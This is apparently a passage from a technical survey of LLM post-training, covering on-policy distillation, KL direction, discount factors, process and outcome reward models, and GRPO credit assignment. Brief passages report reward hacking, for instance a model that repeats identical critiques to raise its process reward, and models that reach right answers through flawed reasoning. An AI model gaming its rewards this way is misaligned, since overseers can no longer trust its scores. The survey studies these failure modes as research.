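$$\text{forward: } \sum_a \pi_T(a) \log \frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_T(a)}.$$

Forward KL is large when the student gives little probability to text that the teacher often produces, and cross-entropy training on the teacher's text minimises it. Reverse KL is large when the student often produces text that the teacher rarely would. Both are zero when the two models' distributions are identical, so the choice between them matters most when the student can't match the teacher exactly.

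Suppose a teacher starts a proof with algebra 49% of the time, geometry 49%, and a muddle of the two 2%. A small student can either spread its probability evenly over the three openings or put 96% on algebra and 2% on each of the others.

| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Mostly algebra | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that spreads its probability evenly, even though that student writes a muddled answer a third of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the student that has settled on one good method, and this tendency is called mode seeking.

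Like dynamic fine-tuning, training with reverse KL teaches the student little about tokens it considers very unlikely. In the Canberra example, if the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 and the other two cities 0.01 each, and the student gives "Canberra" 0.1, forward KL pushes its logit up by 0.88 and reverse KL by 0.56. If the student gives it only 0.001, forward KL pushes the logit up by 0.98 and reverse KL by 0.01. Developers therefore usually run supervised fine-tuning first.

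The direction of the KL divergence and the source of the text are separate choices, since software can compute either direction in any context. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied them independently and found that the learning rate and the KL direction explained substantially more of the differences in results than the source of the text did. On-policy text could still help on harder tasks. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the answers at most 2,000 tokens, so the experiments don't cover long answers, where early mistakes should matter most.

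### What a discount factor of 0 leaves out

Thinking Machines Lab sets the discount factor to 0, so that each token gets credit only for its own score. To see what this omits, start with the full objective, which is the expected sum of the rewards:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big] = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\, \|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

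The parameters affect both the sampled text and the rewards, which contain $-\log \pi_\theta$. Differentiating the rewards adds nothing on average, because the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is zero, as in the baseline identity. This leaves the usual policy gradient with $\gamma = 1$, which splits into two parts:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \Big(\sum_{k=t+1}^{H} r_k\Big) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

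*A Note on Hybrid Online Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for LLMs* (Li, Li and Liu, 2025) proves that the first part is minus the gradient of the reverse KL divergence at each position, with the context held fixed. Summing over the vocabulary gives this part exactly, without a policy gradient, so on-policy distillation at $\gamma = 0$ can be seen as supervised learning on contexts that the student wrote. Sampling one token and applying the policy gradient gives the same update on average, with more noise.

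The second part accounts for a token's effect on later contexts, and it disappears at $\gamma = 0$. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that this part generally doesn't average to zero, because the choice of token affects the text that follows. A discount therefore changes the objective.

Suppose the teacher and student each open a proof with algebra half the time and geometry half the time. The student continues exactly as the teacher would after algebra but badly after geometry, where the remaining divergence adds up to 2. At $\gamma = 0$, both openings get a reward of $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, so their probabilities don't change. At $\gamma = 1$, the reward for geometry also includes the −2 from the rest of the proof. If the student never improves at geometry, the best policy weights each opening by the teacher's probability times $e^{-D}$,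 where $D$ is the remaining divergence. The odds of algebra to geometry become 1 to 0.135, so the student opens with algebra 88% of the time.

*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) proves the general version and calls it a future agreement bias. The full gradient acts like a token-level gradient with an altered teacher that favours tokens after which the student and teacher agree. This helps a student that will never learn geometry, but it may hinder one that could, because that student gets less practice.

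If the student can match the teacher everywhere, both discount factors have the same optimum. The teacher's log-probabilities already contain look-ahead, as the earlier analysis of imitation-trained models showed, but they reflect how the teacher would continue the text. The student may not be able to continue it as well.

Including later rewards also adds noise. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives worst-case variance bounds that grow with the square of the answer's length at $\gamma = 0$ and with its fourth power at $\gamma = 1$. In its toy experiment, larger discount factors made training noisier and less stable. Thinking Machines Lab calls discount factors above 0 more mathematically correct but reports, without giving figures, that they brought no gain in practice. A discount factor of 0 also lets the software score an unfinished answer and train on short pieces.

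### What the cost comparisons count

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, which had already trained on a teacher's text, and both used only maths and programming problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not given |
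| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher in a tenth of the time. But the 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, and Qwen's larger models also went through reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore shows what a developer gains from already having a stronger model, not that discovering the same reasoning ability takes less compute with distillation.

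The Qwen team also concludes that distillation expands the range of problems the student can solve. After distillation, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both shares unchanged. Each exam has 30 problems, so each increase is one extra problem.

Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the approach with Qwen3-8B-Base. Supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts raised it to 70%. The lab estimated by extrapolation that supervised fine-tuning would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score, and that distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute.

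The lower figure assumes that the teacher's text for fine-tuning already exists, and the higher one includes the cost of generating it. Both depend on the extrapolation. The costs also appear to leave out the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes need. Training the student on them took more than twice as much computation as the distillation. As in the Qwen comparison, the training of the teacher doesn't count. (The lab used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better, but calculated the costs for a 32-billion-parameter teacher.)

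In another experiment, the lab trained its own teacher by running 70 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B-Base, then distilled the teacher back into the original base model. The student reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. The teacher and student had the same size and starting point, so the difference comes from copying a policy instead of finding it. Producing a single model this way still requires the 70 steps of reinforcement learning, so distillation saves computation when the teacher already exists or can train several students.

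Distillation can also restore abilities a model has lost. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, then brought instruction following back up to 83% and raised the score on company questions to 41%.

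Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own text preserves its behaviour less well than on-policy distillation does, although the expected update is zero at the start. When the lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own samples, instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. This is probably because each finite batch moves the model slightly, which makes the remaining samples off-policy. In distillation, a fixed teacher pulls the student back after such random moves.

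### Spending outcome rewards on the teacher

*Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, using a limited set of problems with checkable answers. The small model can train on the problems directly, or a larger model can train on them first and then teach the small one. In the second approach, an 8-billion-parameter teacher first trained on the problems with GRPO. The student then trained on the teacher's text with forward KL, and finally on its own text with reverse KL. The table shows the student's accuracy, averaged over 16 samples per problem.

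| Training of the 1.7B student | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9 | 19.8 |
| Full route through the 8B teacher | 79.3 | 25.2 |
| Same route, teacher without GRPO | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| Without the forward-KL stage | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| Without the on-policy stage | 76.0 | 22.4 |

The teacher's size alone didn't help, since the 8-billion-parameter model without GRPO produced a worse student than direct training did. The pattern was the same with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, with 72.8% on MATH before GRPO and 78.6% after. It also held for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student with a 70-billion-parameter teacher. That student scored 55.4% with the original teacher, 59.8% with direct GRPO and 62.1% with the improved teacher.

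The experiment controls for labelled data, because both routes used the same problems, but not for computation. GRPO takes much more computation on an 8-billion-parameter model than on a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The result is therefore most relevant when labelled problems are the scarce resource.

Outcome rewards still helped the student after distillation. Sang and colleagues held back half of the problems, then used them to train the distilled student with GRPO, which raised its MATH score from 75.4% to 78.5%. More training on the half already used raised it only to 75.7%. Using all the problems on the teacher was slightly better, at 79.3%.

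The teacher can be the same size as the student. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) trained a model for dozens of gradient steps on one fixed batch of its own marked answers. The model learned more from the batch than it would have in the usual few steps, but its probabilities also drifted. They then trained the original model using the log-ratio between the overtrained model and the original as a token reward, with limits on how far it could move. The resulting model matched or outperformed the overtrained one, with a much smaller KL divergence from the original. The reward has the same form as the one in *Beyond Imitation*, but outcome-based training replaces the second half of supervised fine-tuning.

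### A teacher that sees the solution

In self-distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model with different prompts. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, put a reference solution in the teacher's prompt and only the problem in the student's. The student writes an answer, and the teacher's probabilities are the training targets at each token. The teacher keeps the model's original parameters throughout training. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

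| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.8 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 30.0 |

Self-distillation beat GRPO by less than one point, but it generated 8 to 12 times fewer tokens on the 4-billion-parameter model. It used one answer per problem, cut off after 1,024 tokens, while GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each. Matching the teacher's whole distribution worked better than scoring only the sampled token. On AIME 2025, the model trained on the whole distribution solved 84.1% of problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 82.1% for the model trained on sampled tokens.

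Each score in the table is the best of several checkpoints, which raises every method's score and makes small differences less reliable. After publication, the team discovered that the student's prompts had lacked the usual chat formatting that the teacher's had included, so some of the training signal may have come from this difference.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), training on 512-token answers lowered Qwen3-4B's average on four competition sets from 62.3 to 59.1. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 34.0 to between 34.3 and 38.1, depending on the length of the training answers. This reverses the earlier pattern, in which the smallest model benefited least relative to GRPO. The method has an inherent difficulty, because a teacher that is given the solution can give a high score to a step that nothing in the problem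 suggests, and the student cannot tell when to take that step.

### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared seven student-teacher pairs over 200 updates. The last column gives the share of the initial accuracy gap that the student closed.

| Student and task | Teacher | Gain in points | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
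| Qwen3-4B, code | The student after RL | 7.7 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | Qwen3-14B | 0.8 | 13% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | The student after RL | 12.0 | 71% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | Skywork-7B (a 7B model after RL) | 6.3 | 20% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | R1-Distill-7B | 2.8 | 16% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Qwen3-4B after RL | 22.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 14% |

Students closed most of the gap with their teacher when the teacher was a further-trained copy of the student. With larger teachers, the divergence stopped falling early, while much of it remained. Under some conditions, training can provably recover a teacher whose parameters are close enough to the student's, but this result can't apply to a teacher of a different size.

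Factors other than closeness also matter. The largest gain in points came from a larger teacher, and in both maths groups the larger teacher with extra reinforcement learning helped much more than the one without it. This agrees with the results of Sang and colleagues.

The team also estimated the part of the gradient that a discount of 0 omits, to see whether omitting it explained the stalls. By these estimates, the loss would still have fallen with that part included at 19 of 20 checkpoints with the 14-billion-parameter teacher, but at only 12 and 13 of 20 with the two 7-billion-parameter teachers. The omission may have slowed some of the maths runs, but it doesn't explain the general pattern.

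Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used a model's earlier version as its teacher. The student, JustRL-1.5B, was a version of R1-Distill-1.5B improved by reinforcement learning, and the teacher was the original R1-Distill-1.5B. Distillation removed almost exactly the gains from reinforcement learning. They then used a teacher that scored slightly higher than the student, R1-Distill-7B, and the student fell to the same level. The student learns the teacher's writing patterns, and a larger model trained on the same data may have patterns similar to those of a small one.

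A teacher's ability to solve the training problems seems to matter less than one would expect. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) found that a teacher with extra reinforcement learning helped the student even when it could solve none of the problems, while a teacher trained with the same recipe as the student didn't help even when it could solve all of them.

A student's failures can still be poor contexts for training. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on problems they currently failed, and accuracy fell in all eight configurations. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when training didn't concentrate on failures. The researchers suggest that training on failures can reinforce errors. This can happen in the arithmetic example, where both lines after the first mistake received positive rewards. DAgger assumes an expert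 who shows how to recover, but a language model's most probable continuation of a faulty solution may repeat the fault.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that in long answers, the teacher's scores get worse farther from the prompt, and that instability begins at late tokens and spreads to earlier ones. Frequent feedback is therefore less useful when the contexts being scored are unlike those the teacher usually processes.

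### Combining teacher scores with outcome rewards

A student that perfectly imitates its teacher also copies the teacher's mistakes. An obvious remedy is to add the checker's verdict:

$$A_t = \hat A + \beta\, r_t,$$

where $\hat A$ is the credit that the whole answer earned from the checker and $\beta$ sets the weight of the teacher's score. According to *RLCSD* (2026), developers of the model MiMo-V2-Flash combined the two signals in its post-training.

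The two terms can have opposite signs. In the first section's lucky answer, the opening line "4 + 5 = 9" received a credit of +0.48. With a teacher score of −3.00 for this line and $\beta = 0.2$, the combined credit is $0.48 - 0.60 = -0.12$. Here the teacher's term corrects the sign, because the line's true advantage is −0.42. But a correct method that the teacher would rarely use could receive the same numbers, and the update would then make that method less likely.

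Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, found that the reward gradient and the teacher's gradient conflicted at about 40% of tokens in self-distillation. This figure doesn't show which signal was right. They consider the difference in the gradients' sizes a bigger problem. The reward gradient was up to 13,000 times as large as the teacher's, so even a slight conflict in direction made the student move away from the teacher. In some runs with a fixed weight, the answers became less varied until training collapsed. Rescaling the gradients and dropping or reducing the teacher's signal at conflicting tokens kept training stable.

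Other methods use the checker to decide when to apply the teacher's scores. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) removes token scores that conflict with the checker's verdict on the answer, and reports better results than standard distillation on maths benchmarks. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) drops whole answers on which the teacher and the checker disagree. Both methods keep the teacher from penalising unusual correct solutions, but they would also discard the teacher's useful low scores on the first line of the lucky answer. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) instead weights each token's score by its predicted effect on the reward.

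Using the two signals one after the other may work better than any of these mixtures. In *Sequential Beats Joint*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by distillation from Qwen3-8B for 60 steps, then switched to GRPO. Every method ran for the same total number of steps.

| Method | Logic puzzles | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 1.9 | 16.2 |
| GRPO only | 49.4 | 28.4 |
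| Distillation only | 53.9 | 31.0 |
| Best mixture of the two signals | 68.9 | 31.6 |
| Distillation, then GRPO | 80.6 | 31.8 |
| Teacher | 59.9 | 50.1 |

On logic puzzles, the sequence beat every mixture by at least 11.7 points, and the student scored well above its teacher. On maths, the sequence's lead over the three strongest alternatives was not significant, and the student still scored far below its teacher.

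The share of puzzles the student could solve at least once in 32 attempts helps explain the order. Distillation alone raised this share from 33.0% to 94.9%, while GRPO alone raised it to only 68.1%. After distillation, the student solved most puzzles at least occasionally, so GRPO had correct solutions to reward and could make them more frequent.

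## Mathematical reasoning: marking each step or only the answer

On-policy distillation scores a step by how likely the teacher would be to write it. For maths problems, developers can instead judge whether each step is sound, or check only the final answer. Most experiments on this choice use a second network as the grader. The grader can be an outcome reward model (ORM), which predicts whether a complete solution is right, or a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step separately, usually line by line.

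### Two early experiments

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K. Human annotators compared the model's solutions with a reference solution and marked the first step that contained false information or had to be undone before the right answer was possible. The step "4 + 5 = 9" in the arithmetic problem therefore counts as a major mistake, although the equation is true. The PRM learned from 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The ORM needed no annotators because a program checked the final answers.

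All the reinforcement learning in this study worked by selecting text and fine-tuning on it. Final-answer training kept solutions with the correct answer, as in STaR. With the ORM, the model wrote 96 solutions and learned from the highest-scoring one. With the PRM, it wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there.

At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a grader chose one. For each of the main methods, annotators checked the working in 200 solutions with right answers. The last column gives the share of those solutions with at least one wrong step.

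| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answers (%) | Flawed working (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| SFT on human solutions | Vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| SFT on human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| SFT on human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| SFT, then training with the ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| SFT, then training with the PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

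The first two rows show the best-known result. Training on final answers gave nearly as many right answers as training on human solutions, but far more of them came from bad reasoning. In one solution, the model wrote that there are two days in a day and still got the right number of face masks. However, the two rows differ in who wrote the training text as well as in what the feedback covered, because Uesato and colleagues count imitation of human solutions as a process-based method.

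The two SFT rows with a grader make a cleaner comparison, and there the PRM's lead is small. It is also uncertain, because the 3.5% figure falls to 0.5% if both annotators must see an error and rises to 6.5% if only one must. Surprisingly, the ORM did well because its step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer internally.

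Using a grader to choose among solutions reduced errors more than training with one, but it requires generating many solutions to every question. When the SFT model wrote a single solution, always taking the most probable token, 41.1% of its answers were wrong. Choosing among 96 solutions with the PRM cut this to 14.1% without changing the model. Training with the PRM cut the single-solution error rate only to 34.4%, and training with the ORM cut it to 31.2%.

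*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) studied reward models only for choosing among a model's solutions. The OpenAI team hired people to label steps from a GPT-4-based model as positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first negative step. The training set has 800,000 labels, about 80 times as many as in the DeepMind study. Labellers mostly saw wrong solutions that the current process reward model rated highly, since each of these exposed an error in the reward model.

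The process reward model (PRM) selected a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem. The outcome reward model (ORM) did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from exams newer than the model's pre-training data, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

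The two graders had learned from different solutions, so the team repeated the comparison with small models, using the large PRM to supply the labels. When trained on identical solutions, step labels produced better graders than whole-solution labels at every dataset size, even when the whole-solution labels rejected correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues conclude that the DeepMind study had too few step labels to show the difference. However, they graded the chosen solutions only by final answer, so they did not measure how often the reasoning was wrong. They also did not use either grader to train the model that wrote the solutions.

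### Step labels without people

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with sampling. A language model called the completer continues the solution several times from a given step, and a program checks the final answers. The soft estimate of the step's worth is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The hard estimate is 1 if any continuation does and 0 otherwise.

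*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes process reward models (PRMs) that judge whether a step is correct from those that predict future success. These judgments can differ. For example, a step that restates the problem is correct but brings the answer no closer. An incorrect step may also do little damage if the model usually notices and repairs that kind of mistake.

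Suppose a model has a 0.4 chance of solving a problem. In one attempt, that chance rises to 0.5 after the first step and 0.6 after the second, then falls to 0.1 after the third, and the model gives a wrong answer. The table shows how different rules score this attempt.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Chance of a hard label of 1, with 8 continuations | Change in success | Final mark minus 0.4 |
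|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 99.6% | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Second | 0.6 | 99.9% | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Third | 0.1 | 57% | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0% | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The final mark penalises the two useful steps as much as the mistake. The hard estimate usually misses the mistake, because it labels a step 1 if even one of eight continuations happens to reach the right answer. With four continuations, the third step would get that label only 34% of the time. Wang and colleagues saw this problem in their data, where more continuations eventually made the hard labels less accurate. At best, 86% of the hard labels agreed with human judgement on 160 steps from GSM8K. That test used four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer. The training labels came from eight continuations by a 7-billion-parameter one, so they may be less accurate.

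The team then used the PRM to give a reward after every solution step during training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that trains a second network to estimate values. The table gives accuracy for Mistral-7B.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO with an ORM | 81.8 | 31.3 |
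| PPO with the PRM | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step rewards added about two points to the score achieved with outcome rewards. Training also removed the advantage of the process reward model (PRM) over a majority vote. Before training, the PRM's choice among 256 solutions scored 37.3% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for the vote. Afterwards, the PRM scored 41.1% and the vote 42.3%. The PRM had learned to grade the old model's solutions and was no longer good enough at grading the improved model's.

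### Rewarding the change in success

A success rate is an awkward reward if each step is credited with the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the solution. In the example, the first step's credit would be 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.2, although the attempt fails. Restating the problem ten times after the second step would add another 6, because the chance of success would remain 0.6 each time.

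*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards each step by how much it changes the success rate. Restating the problem then gets no reward, and the first three steps get +0.1, +0.1 and −0.5. This change is the advantage from the first section, applied to whole steps.

If the success rates are the model's own, however, progress rewards give the same expected update as the final mark. At a discount factor of 0, each step's credit is its advantage, which the policy gradient for the final mark already uses on average. At a discount factor of 1, the changes from a given step onward add up to the final mark minus the success rate before that step. For the four rows of the table, this gives −0.4, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.1. The subtracted rate depends only on the context, so it is a baseline. This is potential-based shaping again. Adding progress rewards to the final mark makes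 the expected update larger without changing its direction. They can reduce noise, but estimating the success rates requires generating continuations.

Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different model, which they call the prover. Their gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(Q^{\pi}(s_h, a_h) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\Big].$$

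Here $a_h$ is a whole step, $Q^{\pi}$ is the trained model's chance of success after that step, $A^{\mu}$ is the change in the prover's chance of success, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the prover term. Each step gets full credit for the final mark through $Q^{\pi}$, but it gets credit only for its own change in the prover's chance, so the prover term effectively has a discount factor of 0.

The choice of prover matters only because the method credits each step with its own change to the prover's chance of success and ignores later changes. If each step also received the later changes, they would sum to the final mark minus the prover's chance before the step. That chance would be just another baseline, so any prover would give the same expected update. Leaving out the later changes makes the objective favour steps the prover can build on, including some that the trained model can't yet build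 on itself.

A good prover has to distinguish the model's good steps from its bad ones without ranking them very differently from the model's own chances of success. A simple prover lets the model make $K$ attempts and counts a success if any of them is right, which raises a success rate of $p$ to $1 - (1-p)^K$. If a good step on a hard problem raises the model's chance from 0.02 to 0.05, it raises the prover's chance from 0.08 to 0.19 with $K = 4$, so the step is easier to detect. But with $K = 32$, the third step in the table would lower the prover's chance by only 0.03, because the prover would almost always recover from the mistake, and a prover that always succeeds gives every step a score of zero.

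In one experiment, models rewarded for a strong prover's success rate, instead of the change in that rate, learned only to rephrase the question, as expected from the restatement arithmetic.

With progress rewards, Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters were over 7% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and learned five to six times as fast. Earlier automatic PRMs improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2%. The 2-billion-parameter SFT model was the best prover for both sizes, even though the models in training soon became more accurate than it was. Progress rewards also preserved variety. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards solved fewer problems than before reinforcement learning, while the one trained on progress rewards still solved more than the outcome-trained one.

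### Why DeepSeek-R1 trained on final answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards from programs that checked the final answer and the layout, instead of marking each step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero started from a pre-trained model of 671 billion parameters and had no supervised fine-tuning. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

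DeepSeek tried PRMs early in development and reports three problems. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. GSM8K solutions divide into lines, but R1-Zero learned to stop halfway, write "wait" and start again, so a mistake and its correction may belong to the same step. Second, steps are hard to judge, because automatic labels can be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, DeepSeek says that a learned grader inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the model finds text that scores well without being good. Retraining the grader in response takes more computation and complicates training.

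*Math-Shepherd* supports the second and third points, because its labels were imperfect and its grader fell behind. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a clear case of reward hacking. Researchers rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, so its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

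Reward hacking affects learned graders in general, though, and DeepSeek also avoided learned ORMs on reasoning tasks because of it. R1-Zero's use of a program instead of a network as the grader is therefore as relevant as its marking of answers instead of steps. DeepSeek still found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions. It judged their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation, but gave no figures. The gains from progress rewards don't contradict this judgement, because they come from much smaller models.

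Checking only the answer also left R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance. This reward is based on the reasoning but given once per answer, so rewarding the reasoning doesn't require a separate reward for each step.

Final-answer rewards may also teach models to guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that search for an answer and verify it on science benchmarks where they should derive it. The paper conjectures that reinforcement learning on final answers encourages this, since such a reward gives a lucky search the same score as a derivation. It does not test the idea by training models both ways, but the flawed working in the DeepMind study is consistent with it.

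### Shared beginnings in GRPO

R1's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares $G$ answers to the same question, 16 in this case, and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token in the answer receives this number. If half of the answers pass, each token in a passing answer gets +1 and each token in a failing one gets −1, whether the token is part of the decisive step or is only punctuation.

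Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that the algorithm nevertheless rewards steps. Suppose a group has four answers to the arithmetic problem. Three open with "3 × 4 = 12", and two of these pass. The fourth opens with "4 + 5 = 9" and fails. The correct opening has the same gradient in all three answers because it appears in the same context, so their advantages, 1 for each pass and −1 for the failure, can be added. The total is 1, or 1/3 per answer. A PRM that scored the opening by its pass rate of 2/3 would give it the same advantage, since (2/3 − 1/2)/(1/2) = 1/3.

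The theorem extends this to every shared beginning. GRPO with final marks has the same loss as a version in which each stretch of text receives the average mark of the answers that share it. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that averages over all the tokens in the group. If the loss were averaged within each answer first, as in the original GRPO, the same opening would get different weights in answers of different lengths.

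The identity correctly describes the existing update but adds no information to it. It is the group-level version of the first section's observation that shared credit matches the true advantage on average. Its practical value depends on how much the answers overlap. In training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 99.8% of groups of six answers had some overlap, but a group counts even if only two of its answers begin with the same word. The share of each answer that lay inside a shared beginning grew sharply as accuracy levelled off, so the implicit step rewards were richest when the model had little left to learn. Once two answers differ by a single token, GRPO treats everything after it as unrelated, even if both go on to use the same method.

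Sullivan and Koller also use their analysis to criticise GRPO. In their example, three of six answers share a beginning. One of these earns a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0, while the remaining three answers earn 0.5 each. The shared beginning averages 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so training makes it less likely even though the best answer starts that way. This effect is tripled because the beginning appears in three answers. Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of answers that share that token.

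This multiplication is correct for the gradient of average reward, since a beginning that the model writes often should count more towards that average. Dividing by the count changes the objective, but it can help a model move away from a mediocre solution that it already produces often. In a toy task with four left-or-right moves, one path earned 1, the other paths with the same first move earned −1, and the rest earned 0.7. By the end of training, GRPO never took the best path, while λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time. On maths benchmarks, the change raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 53.9 to 57.4 with a KL penalty and from 48.4 to 55.8 without one. The second comparison makes the method look better than it is, because GRPO without the penalty scored below the untrained model's 51.8. A 1-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points in one setting and lost 0.2 in the other.

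*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, takes the theorem to suggest that outcome and process supervision differ mainly in where training computes the credit for a step. That view fits step rewards derived from the final mark, such as the pass rate among solutions that share the same opening steps, but not human step labels, which can reject faulty working even when it leads to the right answer.

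### Long tasks done by agents

Much of the work in 2026 concerns agents, models that act over many turns using tools, websites or simulated worlds. A single mark at the end is a weaker signal for agents than for a short maths solution. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that methods such as GRPO estimate the worth of every action from one final reward, and so can't identify which decisions mattered. One remedy, according to *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), is for a language model to review the finished attempt and revise the estimate for each step.

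Some of DeepSeek's objections don't apply to agents, because each action or turn is a natural step and software can often inspect the results before the task is over. *ProCredit* (2026) runs the task's acceptance checks after intermediate turns and rewards the change in progress. For example, if an agent passes one of four checks before a turn and two after it, progress rises from 25% to 50%. The checks measure progress without a learned grader, but they can miss a mistake that only causes trouble later.

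In the paper's comparisons, rewarding progress helped when the credit went to the turn in which the progress occurred. Adding progress only to the score of the whole trajectory did not help, and neither did moving to token-level credit. Discounting the credit of early turns made performance worse.

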